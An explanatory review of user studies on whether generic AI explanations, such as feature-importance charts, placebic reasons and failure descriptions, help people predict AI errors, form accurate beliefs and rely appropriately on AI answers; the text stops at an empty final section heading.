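# Generic explanations of AI answers: what user studies show about understanding and reliance

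## Generic explanations and how their effects are measured

Many AI systems show an explanation with their answers, such as a line of reasons, a chart of the inputs that influenced the answer, or a notice about how the system works. Often every user gets the same one. For example, a bank's AI recommends refusing a loan and shows a bar chart of the five inputs that weighed most. The loan officer has read thousands of applications, so a long bar next to "months at current address" strikes her as odd and she looks again. The applicant has never seen such a chart. Unlike the officer, he knows that he changed jobs in the spring and now earns more than the bank's records show. But the chart ranks the inputs without giving their values, so he can't tell from it that the AI used his old income.

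Researchers have run user studies on explanations like this one with AI systems spanning well over a decade. They have repeatedly examined whether such explanations help people foresee the AI's failures and form accurate beliefs about it, and what people do when the explanation or the answer agrees or conflicts with what they already think.

### What makes an explanation generic

A generic explanation has the same content or format for all users, whatever they know, ask or doubt. Few studies use the word "generic". The nearest established term is "static", which *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses for an explanation that does not change in response to the user's feedback. A static explanation is not always generic, because it can still be tailored to a group. For example, a bank could write one fixed explanation for its officers and another for its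 applicants.

The least informative kind of generic explanation is a boilerplate sentence such as "Because the algorithm needs it", which is phrased like a reason but gives no information. Researchers call these explanations placebic, after the placebo. They are useful in experiments because any effect they have must come from the mere presence of a reason.

A system-level statement is a fixed text that describes the AI as a whole, such as how it works, how accurate it is, or where it fails. It can be quite informative, but it stays the same whether the answer beside it is right or wrong, so users have to work out for themselves whether a particular answer is wrong. The standard warning that AI can make mistakes is among the least informative system-level statements.

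The content of per-answer explanations changes from case to case, but their format stays fixed. A common type is the feature-importance explanation, such as the bank's bar chart, which shows which parts of the input counted most for the output. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, built three versions for a task in which people predicted whether a university student would drop out. One group saw colour highlighting in the student's data table, another saw a bar chart, and the third saw a written text. All three versions gave the same kind of information, and participants could not ask for anything else.

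### Why designers expected explanations to help

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes the field's "running hypothesis" that making systems more transparent helps users understand them, and that users who understand a system will trust it. For decision support, the more specific hope is that a person, such as a loan officer, will read the reasons, notice when one is mistaken or discriminatory, and overrule the answer.

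The weakness of explanations is that the user has to be able to judge the reasons. Miller surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and found that explanation is social, with speakers fitting it to what they think the listener believes. People also pick one or two causes out of many, usually to explain why one thing happened instead of another. A generic explanation isn't fitted to the user's beliefs, and it addresses the alternative the user has in mind only by luck.

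*One Explanation Does Not Fit All* is an early statement of the opposing view within AI research. Arya and colleagues at IBM argued that a doctor may want to see similar past patients, while a refused loan applicant may want to know which factors he could change. A regulator may want to understand the behaviour of the whole system, and a developer may want to know where the model is unsure. They released a software toolkit with eight explanation methods and a decision tree for choosing among them. Their loan scenario illustrates the design argument but is not an experiment, so it does not show whether people decide better with an explanation chosen for them.

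Six years later, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) took much the same position in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*. One of their examples of a bad explanation is giving a layperson a chart from SHAP, a popular method for scoring each input's contribution, as the reason for refusing credit. They also list five purposes that explanations serve, among them raising acceptance of a system and exposing its faulty reasoning. These two purposes can conflict, because an explanation that makes people accept more answers succeeds at the first even when the answers are wrong. A claim that explanations "work" therefore means little unless the reader knows what the researchers measured.

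### What the studies measure

In a prediction test, people guess what the AI will output on a new case, or whether it will be right. In the second kind of test, people can score well by always guessing "right". In belief studies, people answer questions about their mental model, the beliefs about how the system works that they use to predict what it will do. Decision experiments measure reliance, which means adopting the AI's answer as one's own decision. Overreliance is accepting a wrong answer, underreliance is rejecting a right one, and appropriate reliance is avoiding both. Stated trust is the trust people report on a questionnaire, for instance by rating their agreement with "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food".

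*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested whether one outcome can substitute for another. A simulated AI judged from photographs of meals whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained its verdicts either by showing four similar meals or by listing the ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's verdicts and were right 64% of the time with either explanation. They trusted the explanations that showed similar meals slightly more.

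In the second experiment, people judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. The 65 participants who saw explanations now trusted the ingredient lists more (3.68 against 3.44 on a five-point scale). But when the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 63% of the time with the similar plates and 48% with the ingredient lists. The prediction test had not shown this 15-point difference, and participants put more trust in the explanations they did worse with in these cases. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that a prediction test forces people to study the explanation, while someone making a decision can ignore it. The study used one task and a modest sample, but they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

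A much larger set of experiments similarly found that people who could predict an AI better did not necessarily use it better. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) gave 3,800 participants models that behaved identically but differed in how many inputs they used and whether people could see inside them. Participants were better at predicting what a model would do when it used few inputs and they could see inside it. However, they did not follow that model more closely when doing so would have helped, and seeing inside a model made them worse at catching its large mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in.

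Stated trust is also an imperfect stand-in for reliance because trust is an attitude towards a whole system, while reliance is behaviour on a particular case. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2025) that people may rely on a system they distrust when they are short of time, or ignore one they trust when they are sure of their own judgement. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), a rating of relatedness to the AI that included questions about trust correlated weakly with both accuracy (r = 0.26) and overreliance (r = 0.22). A high rating therefore cannot show whether someone is making accurate decisions or relying on the AI too much.

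Satisfaction ratings can also fail to distinguish useful explanations from empty ones. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who received actionable explanations, which contained information they could use in the task, made an average error of 2.52 per selection in the test rounds, compared with 3.05 for people who received placebic, or empty, explanations. Satisfaction with the practice rounds did not differ significantly between the groups. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) concludes from a similar comparison that a study using only surveys might have found empty explanations just as good as useful ones.

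A user who correctly believes that an AI errs in a quarter of cases may still have no idea whether a particular answer is wrong.

### One-step and two-step workflows

How much researchers can learn about reliance from a decision experiment depends on when people see the AI's answer. In a one-step workflow, people see the case and the answer together, then decide. In a two-step workflow, they decide alone, see the answer, and decide again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, and 20 of them used a design with two or more steps.

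The first decision in a two-step study shows what the person would have done without help. When someone gives the same wrong answer as the AI, a one-step study can't show whether the AI misled them or they would have made the mistake anyway. A two-step study measures reliance from the cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. On a yes/no question, one of those two answers must be right, which leaves the four outcomes set out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025). A person whose first answer was right either keeps it or switches to the AI's wrong one, which is overreliance. A person whose first answer was wrong either accepts the AI's correction or rejects it, which is underreliance. No conclusion about reliance is drawn when the first answer already matched the AI's.

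Other researchers use an older convention, which counts people as over-reliant if their final answer matches the AI's wrong answer, even if they had chosen it before seeing the AI's. Raees and Papangelis found this convention in 10 of the 22 studies they examined, and the stricter count in another 10. Two papers can therefore report quite different levels of overreliance for identical behaviour.

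Two-step studies often report the switch rate, the share of disagreements in which a person switches from their first choice to the AI's. Spillner and colleagues recommend it as a way to measure trust without a questionnaire. The rate alone doesn't show whether people were right to switch.

The two-step workflow also has a drawback, because asking for a first decision changes the behaviour under study. People may anchor on that decision, and Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent first judgement. In their reanalysis of one experiment comparing the workflows, the two-step group accepted fewer of the AI's answers and made fewer correct decisions. Other experiments have found that a first decision improves the joint human-AI result. Acceptance rates from the two designs are not safe to compare directly.

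### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes/no questions and gets 70 right. Users cannot tell the right answers from the wrong ones, so they accept 80% of each. They accept 56 of the 70 right answers and reject 6 of the 30 wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer to a yes/no question gives the right one, so users make 62 correct decisions in total.

The designer then adds an explanation, and acceptance rises to 90% for right and wrong answers alike. Users now accept 63 right answers and reject 3 wrong ones, so they make 66 correct decisions and their accuracy rises by four points. But they are no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they accept 27 wrong answers, up from 24.

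If the AI is right on only 40 of the 100 questions, the same change reduces correct decisions from 44 to 42.

| Situation | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right on 70, no explanation | 56 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 62 |
| AI right on 70, explanation raises all acceptance | 63 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 66 |
| AI right on 70, explanation helps users spot errors | 56 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 66 |
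| AI right on 40, no explanation | 32 of 40 | 12 of 60 | 44 |
| AI right on 40, explanation raises all acceptance | 36 of 40 | 6 of 60 | 42 |

The third row is the worrying one because the explanation does what its designers hoped, but the total is again 66, so a study that reported only accuracy could not distinguish this case from the second row.

Schoeffer and colleagues give the general rule. If the AI is right with probability p and users accept a share a of its answers blindly, the expected accuracy is

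a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)·a

The factor 2p − 1 is positive when the AI is right more than 50% of the time, so accuracy rises with acceptance, up to the AI's own level. They restrict their analysis to that case. The factor is negative when the AI is right less than 50% of the time, as in the last two rows.

Reporting the overall acceptance rate does not solve the problem. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) considers an AI that is right two-thirds of the time and whose advice people follow two-thirds of the time. These people's accuracy could be anything from 33% to 100%, depending on which third of the advice they reject. Luck also matters when a study has few cases. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that if an AI answers seven of ten questions correctly and a user accepts seven of its answers at random, the user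 has an 18.3% chance of beating the AI.

Results have to separate how often people accepted the AI's right answers from how often they accepted its wrong ones. Schoeffer and colleagues did this for a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, using its published totals. The AI was right about 67% of the time, and people who saw static explanations accepted roughly 86% of its answers. The breakdown works out to about 85% of the right answers and 87% of the wrong ones, which is blind or nearly blind acceptance.

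The split is also useful because researchers often choose the AI's accuracy in laboratory studies. Spillner and colleagues found that simple models predicted student dropout with over 95% accuracy, but they limited their AI to 73% so that there would be enough errors to study. By the formula above, a ten-point rise in blind acceptance adds 4.6 points of accuracy when the AI is 73% accurate and 9 points when it is 95% accurate. An explanation could therefore seem about twice as effective with the more accurate AI, even if it didn't help people catch any more errors.

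## Prediction tests: can people foresee when the AI will fail?

Someone who understands an AI should be able to predict its answers, including its mistakes, and a good explanation should make those predictions more accurate. Researchers use prediction tests to check this without asking participants to make a decision.

### How the test works

In the forward version, people predict the AI's answers for new cases. A loan officer might see 16 old applications with the AI's recommendations, then predict its recommendations for 16 new ones. She then reviews the old applications again with bar charts explaining the AI's recommendations, and repeats her predictions for the new ones. If her score rises, the charts probably helped. She must not see charts for the new applications, because a chart on which every long bar counts against the applicant would reveal the AI's recommendation.

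In the counterfactual version, the participant sees an application, the AI's recommendation and the chart that explains it. She then predicts what the AI would recommend if the same applicant had lived two years longer at the current address. To do this well, she has to work out which of the reasons would still hold after the change.

In failure prediction, people judge only whether the AI will be right or wrong. This comes closest to what the officer needs at work, where she has to choose which recommendations to check.

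Scores on these tests are easy to misread. Suppose the bank's AI is right on 90 of 100 applications. An officer who says "right" every time scores 90% without foreseeing any failures. A group that scores 85% with the help of charts would have done better by ignoring them and always saying "right". The forward version has the same weakness when people can easily tell the correct answer themselves, because they can predict that answer every time and get a score equal to the AI's accuracy.

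People tend to assume that the AI is always right, even without prompting. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, showed 41 people 89 photographs and asked which of two labels, one of them correct, an image classifier had given each photograph. People chose the correct label in 73% of trials, although the classifier had labelled only 30 of the 89 photographs correctly.

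Yang and colleagues think that people assume the AI sees what they see, and that they judge an explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. They expressed this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence:

P(c | e, x) ∝ p(e | c, x) · P(c | x)

Here x is the photograph, c is a label, and e is the explanation, a saliency map that highlights the parts of the photograph that influenced the classifier most. P(c | x) is how likely people think it is, before they see the map, that the AI chose label c. The term p(e | c, x) is large when the map resembles the regions that people would mark to justify c, and it falls exponentially as the resemblance weakens. Other participants drew those regions. The formula's predictions correlated strongly (0.86) with the guesses of 46 people who saw the maps.

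On this account, when the classifier relied on something odd, a map helps people if the classifier was wrong and misleads them if it was right. Consistent with this, the maps improved predictions by 14 percentage points on the classifier's errors and lowered them by about 3 points on its correct answers. The overall gain was 8 points, but the classifier was wrong on two-thirds of the photographs. If the same effects held for a classifier that is right nine times in ten, the maps would make predictions about one point worse overall.

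A fair test therefore compares every score with the score the rule would get, or uses cases where the AI is wrong half the time, so that the rule scores only 50%.

### Practice with feedback

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, tested people on a system called Vicki that answers questions about photographs. Vicki had habits that a person could learn. When asked the colour of a small object, it might name the dominant colour of the whole picture. When asked whether it was raining, it usually answered no. The researchers gave each of 280 online workers a single question, such as "How many people are there?", with 50 photographs for practice and then 50 for the test.

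Some workers predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly. Always guessing "correctly" would have scored 58.3%. Workers who got no feedback scored 62.7%, and those who were told after each practice guess whether Vicki had been right scored about 13 points higher. Other workers predicted Vicki's exact answer, and feedback raised their score from 21.3% to 51.1%. Always naming Vicki's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.4%, so workers beat this rule only after practising with feedback.

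Explanations made no significant difference. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried them with feedback, without feedback, and during practice only. Each group saw one fixed format: a bar chart of Vicki's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves; a map of the image regions and question words that Vicki weighted most; or a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that traces an answer back to parts of the picture.

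The researchers also trained small programs to predict Vicki's failures, which gives some idea of how much useful information the explanations contained. A program that used only Vicki's top five confidence values reached 61.4%, hardly better than the rule, so people could not have learned much from the bar chart. A program that used the question and general features of the photograph reached 65%, and one that used the question and the Grad-CAM heat map reached 73.1%. The heat maps apparently contained information about failures that people did not manage to use. The comparison is loose, because the programs trained on far more examples than the workers saw, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues draw no conclusions from it. They mention that when they piloted the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

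Feedback succeeded, but each worker practised on only one question, which must be close to the easiest setting for learning an AI's habits.

### Five explanation methods on balanced cases

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, objected that earlier tests, including the one with Vicki, had explained the same cases that people were predicting, so an explanation could give the answer away. This flaw should have made explanations look more useful, so their failure to improve predictions about Vicki is more convincing. But it also meant that nobody had cleanly measured how much explanations help.

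Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one task, an AI judged whether film reviews were positive, and in the other, one judged whether people earned over $50,000 a year. The students predicted the AI's output for each case before and after seeing explanations. The AI was wrong on half the cases in the forward test, and half of the alterations in the counterfactual test changed its output. Within a task, everyone worked on the same cases, and everyone given the same explanation method saw its explanations in the same format.

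The table gives the change in percentage points. Every answer counts once under a task and once under a type of test.

| Method | What people saw | Film reviews | Incomes | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | The inputs that weighed most, with their weights | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule under which the output would almost always be the same | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
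| Prototype | The most similar known case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits that flip the output | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | A combination of all four | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes with an asterisk were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons. The margins of error were around nine or ten points either way, so the other methods could still have moderate benefits. The students also did fairly well before they saw any explanation, scoring 69.7% on the forward test after studying 16 unexplained examples. Naming the true answer every time would have earned 50%.

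In one failure from the counterfactual test, the AI had judged a film review positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the only condition for this. When "teary" replaced "bittersweet", the output changed to negative. Anchor's rule covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet", so it gave no clue about what would happen without the word. After seeing one of the explanations, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right.

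The students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system gave its answer. They rated the composite explanations among the best, although these did not clearly improve their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that raising a rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in correct predictions of between -2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

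### Changing an output without being able to predict it

Some of these students said they had trouble remembering the examples by the time they had to predict. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) reduced that problem and gave people far more contact with the AI. Its 173 participants each spent about 90 minutes with an AI that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. They guessed how the AI would classify a review, then edited the review to make the AI less confident in its classification, and watched its confidence change as they typed. By the end, they had seen its output on about 225 versions of the reviews. During practice, most groups also saw highlights on the words that counted most toward the classification. After every two practice reviews, participants got a test review without highlights.

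Explanations did not improve people's predictions. For the more complex of the two AIs, based on the language model BERT, people without explanations correctly predicted 57.1% of verdicts. The groups with explanations scored between 55.7% and 60.5%, and none of the differences was significant. People would score roughly the same by giving their own opinion of each review. Humans are right about 60% of the time on this task and the AI was right 90% of the time, so if their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 58% of reviews.

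In the editing task, by contrast, one group saw the highlights plus a fixed list of 40 words, the 20 most strongly linked with each verdict. Arora and colleagues took the list from a simpler model they had trained to imitate the AI. On test reviews, this group's edits flipped 31.6% of verdicts, compared with 12.4% for people without explanations and 7.7% for people who saw only LIME highlights.

The same group predicted the AI's verdicts no better than anyone else. Arora and colleagues argue that prediction is harder than editing because a person has to know how all the words in a review combine, whereas someone editing a review can succeed by knowing a few words that push the AI one way. The useful part was the word list, a system-level statement, which gave people some control over the AI, but they still couldn't foresee its verdict on an ordinary review.

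### A significant gain that barely beats the rule

Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, reported that an explanation improved prediction. Their 149 participants saw 60 photographs, most of them of sports, in three blocks of 20. For each photograph, they said whether it was about baseball, predicted whether a classifier would label it as baseball, and then saw the classifier's label. The classifier was right on 14 of the 20 photographs in each block. From the second block on, one group also saw the four photographs most similar to each one, as measured by the classifier's internal features. Everyone in that group saw the same four for a given photograph.

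| Block | Correct predictions, control group | Correct predictions, similar-images group | "Always right" rule | Own labels correct, similar-images group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (no similar images yet) | 12.0 | 12.3 | 14 | 98.9% |
| Second | 13.4 | 13.9 | 14 | 92.4% |
| Third | 12.8 | 14.3 | 14 | 93.4% |

In the last block, the group that saw similar images scored 14.3 out of 20 (71.5%), and the difference from the control group is highly significant. Glasgow and colleagues conclude that the similar images improved prediction, which is true relative to the control group. But participants could have scored 70% by assuming the classifier was always right.

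The control group never reached 14. Its members labelled about 98% of the photographs correctly themselves, so they would have scored nearly 14 by predicting their own label each time. Instead, they tried to predict the AI's errors and, on balance, expected them on the wrong photographs. One participant wrote, "The only thing that changed over the course of the experiment was my confusion."

People predicted the classifier's answer better when more of the four similar images matched it. This suggests that many went with the majority of the images, which can work without any idea of why the classifier errs.

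People who saw the similar images made better predictions but became worse at saying whether the photograph itself was about baseball. In the last block, they made about 1.5 more correct predictions than the control group but mislabelled roughly one more photograph out of 20. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the similar images changed how people perceived the photographs. For someone whose job is to check the AI, the loss matters more than the gain, because she needs her own view of the case to notice that the AI is wrong.

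### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, so users don't have to interpret a heat map or a list of weights. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations help people predict the model's other answers. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question and the answer from GPT-4, a model released in 2023. They then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question, first without its explanation of the original answer and then with it. For example, "Do all birds fly?" might be followed by "Do some birds fly?"

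The explanations raised prediction accuracy from 61.4% to 63.4% and average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Hong and Roth present the result as a modest benefit and acknowledge that the sample was too small to measure small effects well. The rise in confidence is worrying because people became much surer of predictions that were hardly better.

The volunteers' written comments show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also settled the follow-up question. One explanation mentioned programmes that give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and a volunteer used this to work out the answer about which students are guaranteed lunch. Explanations misled people when they contained a persuasive detail that didn't decide the new question. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, so a volunteer concluded that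 the model would call police work dangerous. Follow-up questions that changed a basic assumption were the hardest. Accuracy on these rose only from 36% to 40%, still below the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

Hong and Roth also gave the test to language models acting as judges in place of people. Explanations raised scores by an average of about 15 points with a strong judge and about 31 with a weak one. Part of this gain may come from the set-up. The judge first decided whether the answer could be inferred at all, so an explanation could raise the score just by making the judge more willing to guess. On the questions that people had also answered, the judge's guess matched the human one about 60% of the time, which is not much for a yes/no question. Someone who ran only the automated test would have concluded that the explanations worked very well.

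AI stand-ins can also hide a benefit of explanations. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) showed how a stand-in can score well without using the explanation. In the study, language models predicted the outputs of text classifiers on cases where the classifier was wrong half the time. Always naming the correct category would score 50%. On several datasets, a stand-in that saw only the task description and the category names scored above 70%, so it repeated at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. It was apparently classifying the texts itself and getting many of the same ones wrong. Explanations changed its predictions only slightly.

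The usual remedy is to replace the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the stand-in has to learn from the explanations. Poché and colleagues found that the best-scoring explanation under this rule just named the category, for example "surgeon", which showed what the label meant but nothing about how the classifier works. Their stand-ins were fairly small models, with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. Until someone shows that they do, a high score from a stand-in is weak evidence about people.

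### Describing failures instead of giving reasons

Most of the explanations above give reasons for single answers. A method such as LIME produces these reasons the same way whether the AI is right or wrong, so a person can use them to foresee a failure only by noticing that a reason is bad.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested fixed descriptions of the kinds of case on which the AI fails, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Writing such a description requires comparing many of the AI's answers with the truth, and an explanation of a single answer doesn't include that comparison. Practice with feedback gives people the answers and outcomes to compare, which may be why it helped with Vicki. But Glasgow's control group also got feedback on every photograph and still did worse than the rule.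 A written description saves people from having to find the pattern themselves.

The experiment had 225 participants and three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 had an AI's answers, and 25 had the answers plus the descriptions. The AI was simulated. The researchers told people it was 90% accurate, but its actual accuracy was 73%. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, 2 of 5 cases from one weak group and 1 of 5 from another. For hotel reviews, the weak groups were reviews under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. The descriptions appeared only on the ten cases from the weak groups.

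Cabrera and colleagues measured the accuracy of people's decisions, not their predictions, so the study only indirectly tests whether people can foresee the AI's failures. The descriptions in effect gave people the prediction, and people had to act on it. On the reviews and the birds, people with descriptions were significantly more accurate than people working alone. But they were not significantly more accurate overall on any task than people who had the AI without descriptions.

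The clearest success was with two similar species of woodpecker. People working alone could tell them apart reasonably well. People who saw the AI's answers without the description did significantly worse, because they followed its mistakes. Adding the description brought accuracy back up to about the level of people working alone. It worked here because people could identify the bird themselves once they knew not to rely on the AI.

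On the hotel reviews, the descriptions did not improve accuracy on the cases they warned about. The gain came from the other reviews, where people relied more on an AI that was nearly always right. This is surprising because a warning should be easiest to use on a yes/no question. If the AI is right on only 20% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the best policy is to give the opposite answer. Someone who did this for both groups the descriptions warned about and followed the AI everywhere else would have been right on 26 of 30 reviews, or 87%. On average, participants scored below the AI's own 73%. The better policy required calling a review fake merely because an unreliable AI had called it genuine, and apparently few participants were willing to do that consistently.

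On the satellite images, the descriptions made no significant difference, either overall or on the weak groups. People working alone were right about 90% of the time, so they had little to gain from an AI that was less accurate than they were.

The test conditions were also more favourable than real use would be. The descriptions were true by design, whereas a developer would first have to discover where the AI fails. They appeared beside exactly the cases they applied to, but a user who reads a list of weak spots once, when first opening the system, has to remember it and recognise each case it covers.

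## Studies of what users believe about how the AI works

A prediction test shows whether someone can guess the AI's answers, but not why they guess as they do. Suppose two loan officers both predict that the bank's AI will refuse an applicant. One knows that the AI gives missed payments a lot of weight, and the other would have refused him herself. They get the same score, but only the first would realise that an error in the payment record could change the answer. To tell them apart, researchers have to ask how they think the AI decides.

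### How researchers find out what people believe

A questionnaire is the quickest method, and its answers are easy to compare. Participants might estimate how often the AI is right, or mark statements about it as true or false. But a questionnaire can only reveal misconceptions that the researchers thought to ask about. For example, an applicant who believes that the bank's AI reads his social media posts can't report this on a questionnaire that asks only about income and address.

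Interviewers can ask participants how they reached an answer, which often reveals the misconception behind it. Interviews are slow, so the samples are small. The questions can also create the beliefs they are meant to uncover, because a participant asked for the AI's three most important inputs will usually name three, even if she had never thought about it.

In a think-aloud session, people say what they are thinking while they use the system. This records beliefs as they form but misses any that people don't put into words. Talking may also make people study an explanation more closely than they otherwise would.

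Researchers can also ask users to describe in writing how the system works, then score the description against the real system. This avoids suggesting answers, but a short description may leave out things the user knows. The score also depends on which facts the researchers chose to credit.

### Truthful explanations and complete ones

Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013), in *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, tested whether designers are right to keep explanations simple. They gave 17 people without a computer science background up to eight song recommendations each. The recommender picked artists liked by listeners with similar taste, then chose songs by those artists using 100 decision trees, which are chains of simple tests on features such as loudness or tempo. Each tree in effect voted on whether the person would like the song.

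Each participant got explanations on paper, in the same format as the rest of their group but for different songs. The researchers varied how much of the system the sheets covered (completeness) and how accurately they described the parts they covered (truthfulness). The most truthful sheets showed four of the system's 100 decision trees. Less truthful sheets showed one tree that imitated all 100, and the least truthful showed a tree with a single feature. The most complete sheets included a flow chart of the whole process and all 15 similar listeners, while the least complete had no flow chart and showed five listeners.

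After each song, a researcher asked participants why the system had recommended it, and they answered more questions at the end. Their score was the number of correct statements minus incorrect ones, converted to a scale from 0 to 10. Someone who said nothing would therefore get the same score as someone who made as many correct statements as incorrect ones.

The group with the most truthful and complete sheets achieved three of the four highest scores, including the best, 8.4. Kulesza and colleagues had expected these sheets to overwhelm people and the middling ones to work best, but most of the group with middling sheets scored near the bottom, as did people whose sheets were truthful but incomplete. Completeness seemed to matter more than truthfulness. In the two groups with the most complete sheets, people named an average of 5.5 features that the recommender used and 4.6 that it didn't,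 so even they were wrong almost as often as they were right. The other groups averaged 4.3 correct features and 6.3 incorrect ones.

Every participant at some point assumed the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a sheet listing everything it used. One woman had read the list several times before she asked whether the recommender used lyrics.

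The researchers also estimated whether people thought the explanations were worth the trouble by subtracting ratings of mental demand, effort and frustration from ratings of how worthwhile the time had been. People with complete but heavily simplified sheets had the highest scores, more than three times those of the two groups with less complete sheets. But the three people who trusted their explanations least were also in this group. One of them couldn't understand why loudness kept appearing on the sheets as the reason.

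Each group had only four or five people, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the ranking. Every group got an explanation, so the study can't show whether any of the sheets were better than none. The flow chart described the process that participants got credit for describing, which gave an advantage to the people who had it.

### Explaining a game-playing agent

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues ran a much larger study, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which included a group without explanations. The 124 participants watched an AI agent play a simple war game in which its tank chose one of several objects to attack. The agent had learned to play by reinforcement learning, improving through trial and error to earn more points. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted the agent's choice and gave their reasons, then saw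 what it did, along with any explanation their group received.

One group saw reward bars. The agent estimated how many points an attack would eventually bring in each of six categories, such as damage to enemy forts or damage to friendly ones. It then added these up:

Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

Here s is the state of the game, a is a possible attack, and Q_c is the expected number of points in category c. The agent chose the attack with the largest total, and the bars showed how much each category contributed to it.

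Another group saw saliency maps, which highlighted the objects that affected these estimates most. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of an object, for example by turning an enemy into a friend, and measured how far the estimate moved:

Δ = |Q_c(s′, a) − Q_c(s, a)|

Here s′ is the altered state. Because the formula takes the absolute value, the map doesn't show whether a bright object raised or lowered the estimate. A third group saw both the bars and the maps.

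At the end, participants described in their own words how the agent worked. Only the group with both explanations described it significantly better than the group with none. But this group also had a disproportionately high mental load, measured with NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire about demands such as effort and frustration. In some situations, this group also predicted the agent's next move worse than every other group. Similarly, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see inside a model were worse at catching its large mistakes.

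The good result may partly reflect how the answers were scored. Participants earned full marks by writing that the agent acted consistently, tried to maximise its score, attacked enemies instead of friends, and preferred large, healthy targets. A person who knew the rules of the game could probably guess some of this without understanding the agent. These were also the principles its designers wanted it to follow. The agent learned its behaviour over 30,000 practice games and chose well in most situations, but not all. A participant who noticed a lapse might have earned little for it, although lapses are what a supervisor most needs to know about.

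### Early successes and early failures

People also form beliefs from the answers they happen to see first. In the 2022 paper *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues asked 110 students to check whether kitchen staff had followed rules such as cutting carrots only on rectangular boards. The students used an AI tool to search 30 cooking videos for particular actions and ingredients. The tool recognised some things well, such as carrots, and others badly, such as pineapples.

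All participants checked the same rules, but about half started with four that the tool handled well, and the rest started with four that it handled badly. About half of each group also saw explanations in a fixed format. The explanations marked the parts of the video the tool had relied on, listed the activities it had detected there, and showed its confidence in each ingredient, action and location.

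Students who saw the tool succeed first made more mistakes about the rules, apparently because they accepted too many of its results. Students who saw it fail first made fewer mistakes but underestimated how accurate it was on the things it did well. The early failures apparently influenced them more than the successes they saw later.

Nourani and colleagues conclude that early successes gave people a better mental model of the tool's strengths. But these people may simply have thought well of the tool in general, which would make their estimates more accurate wherever it was good. They were not significantly better at estimating its accuracy on the things it did badly. The researchers suspect that some of these weaknesses were hard to notice. Students could discover that the tool had missed a video only by looking through the rejected videos, which were usually the longer list.

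Explanations didn't remove the effect of the order in which students saw the tool succeed and fail, and they didn't help students predict whether it would match a given picture to a search. Students predicted correctly 59.9% of the time with explanations and 60.1% without, where guessing would give 50%. But students with explanations were significantly more confident in their predictions. The increase was clear among those who had seen the tool fail first, so the explanations seem to have restored their confidence without giving them better reason for it.

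The loan officer's opinion of the bank's AI could therefore depend on which applications arrive in her first week. If they are easy, she may come to trust it too much, and a chart beside every answer probably won't correct that.

### How a true explanation produces a false belief

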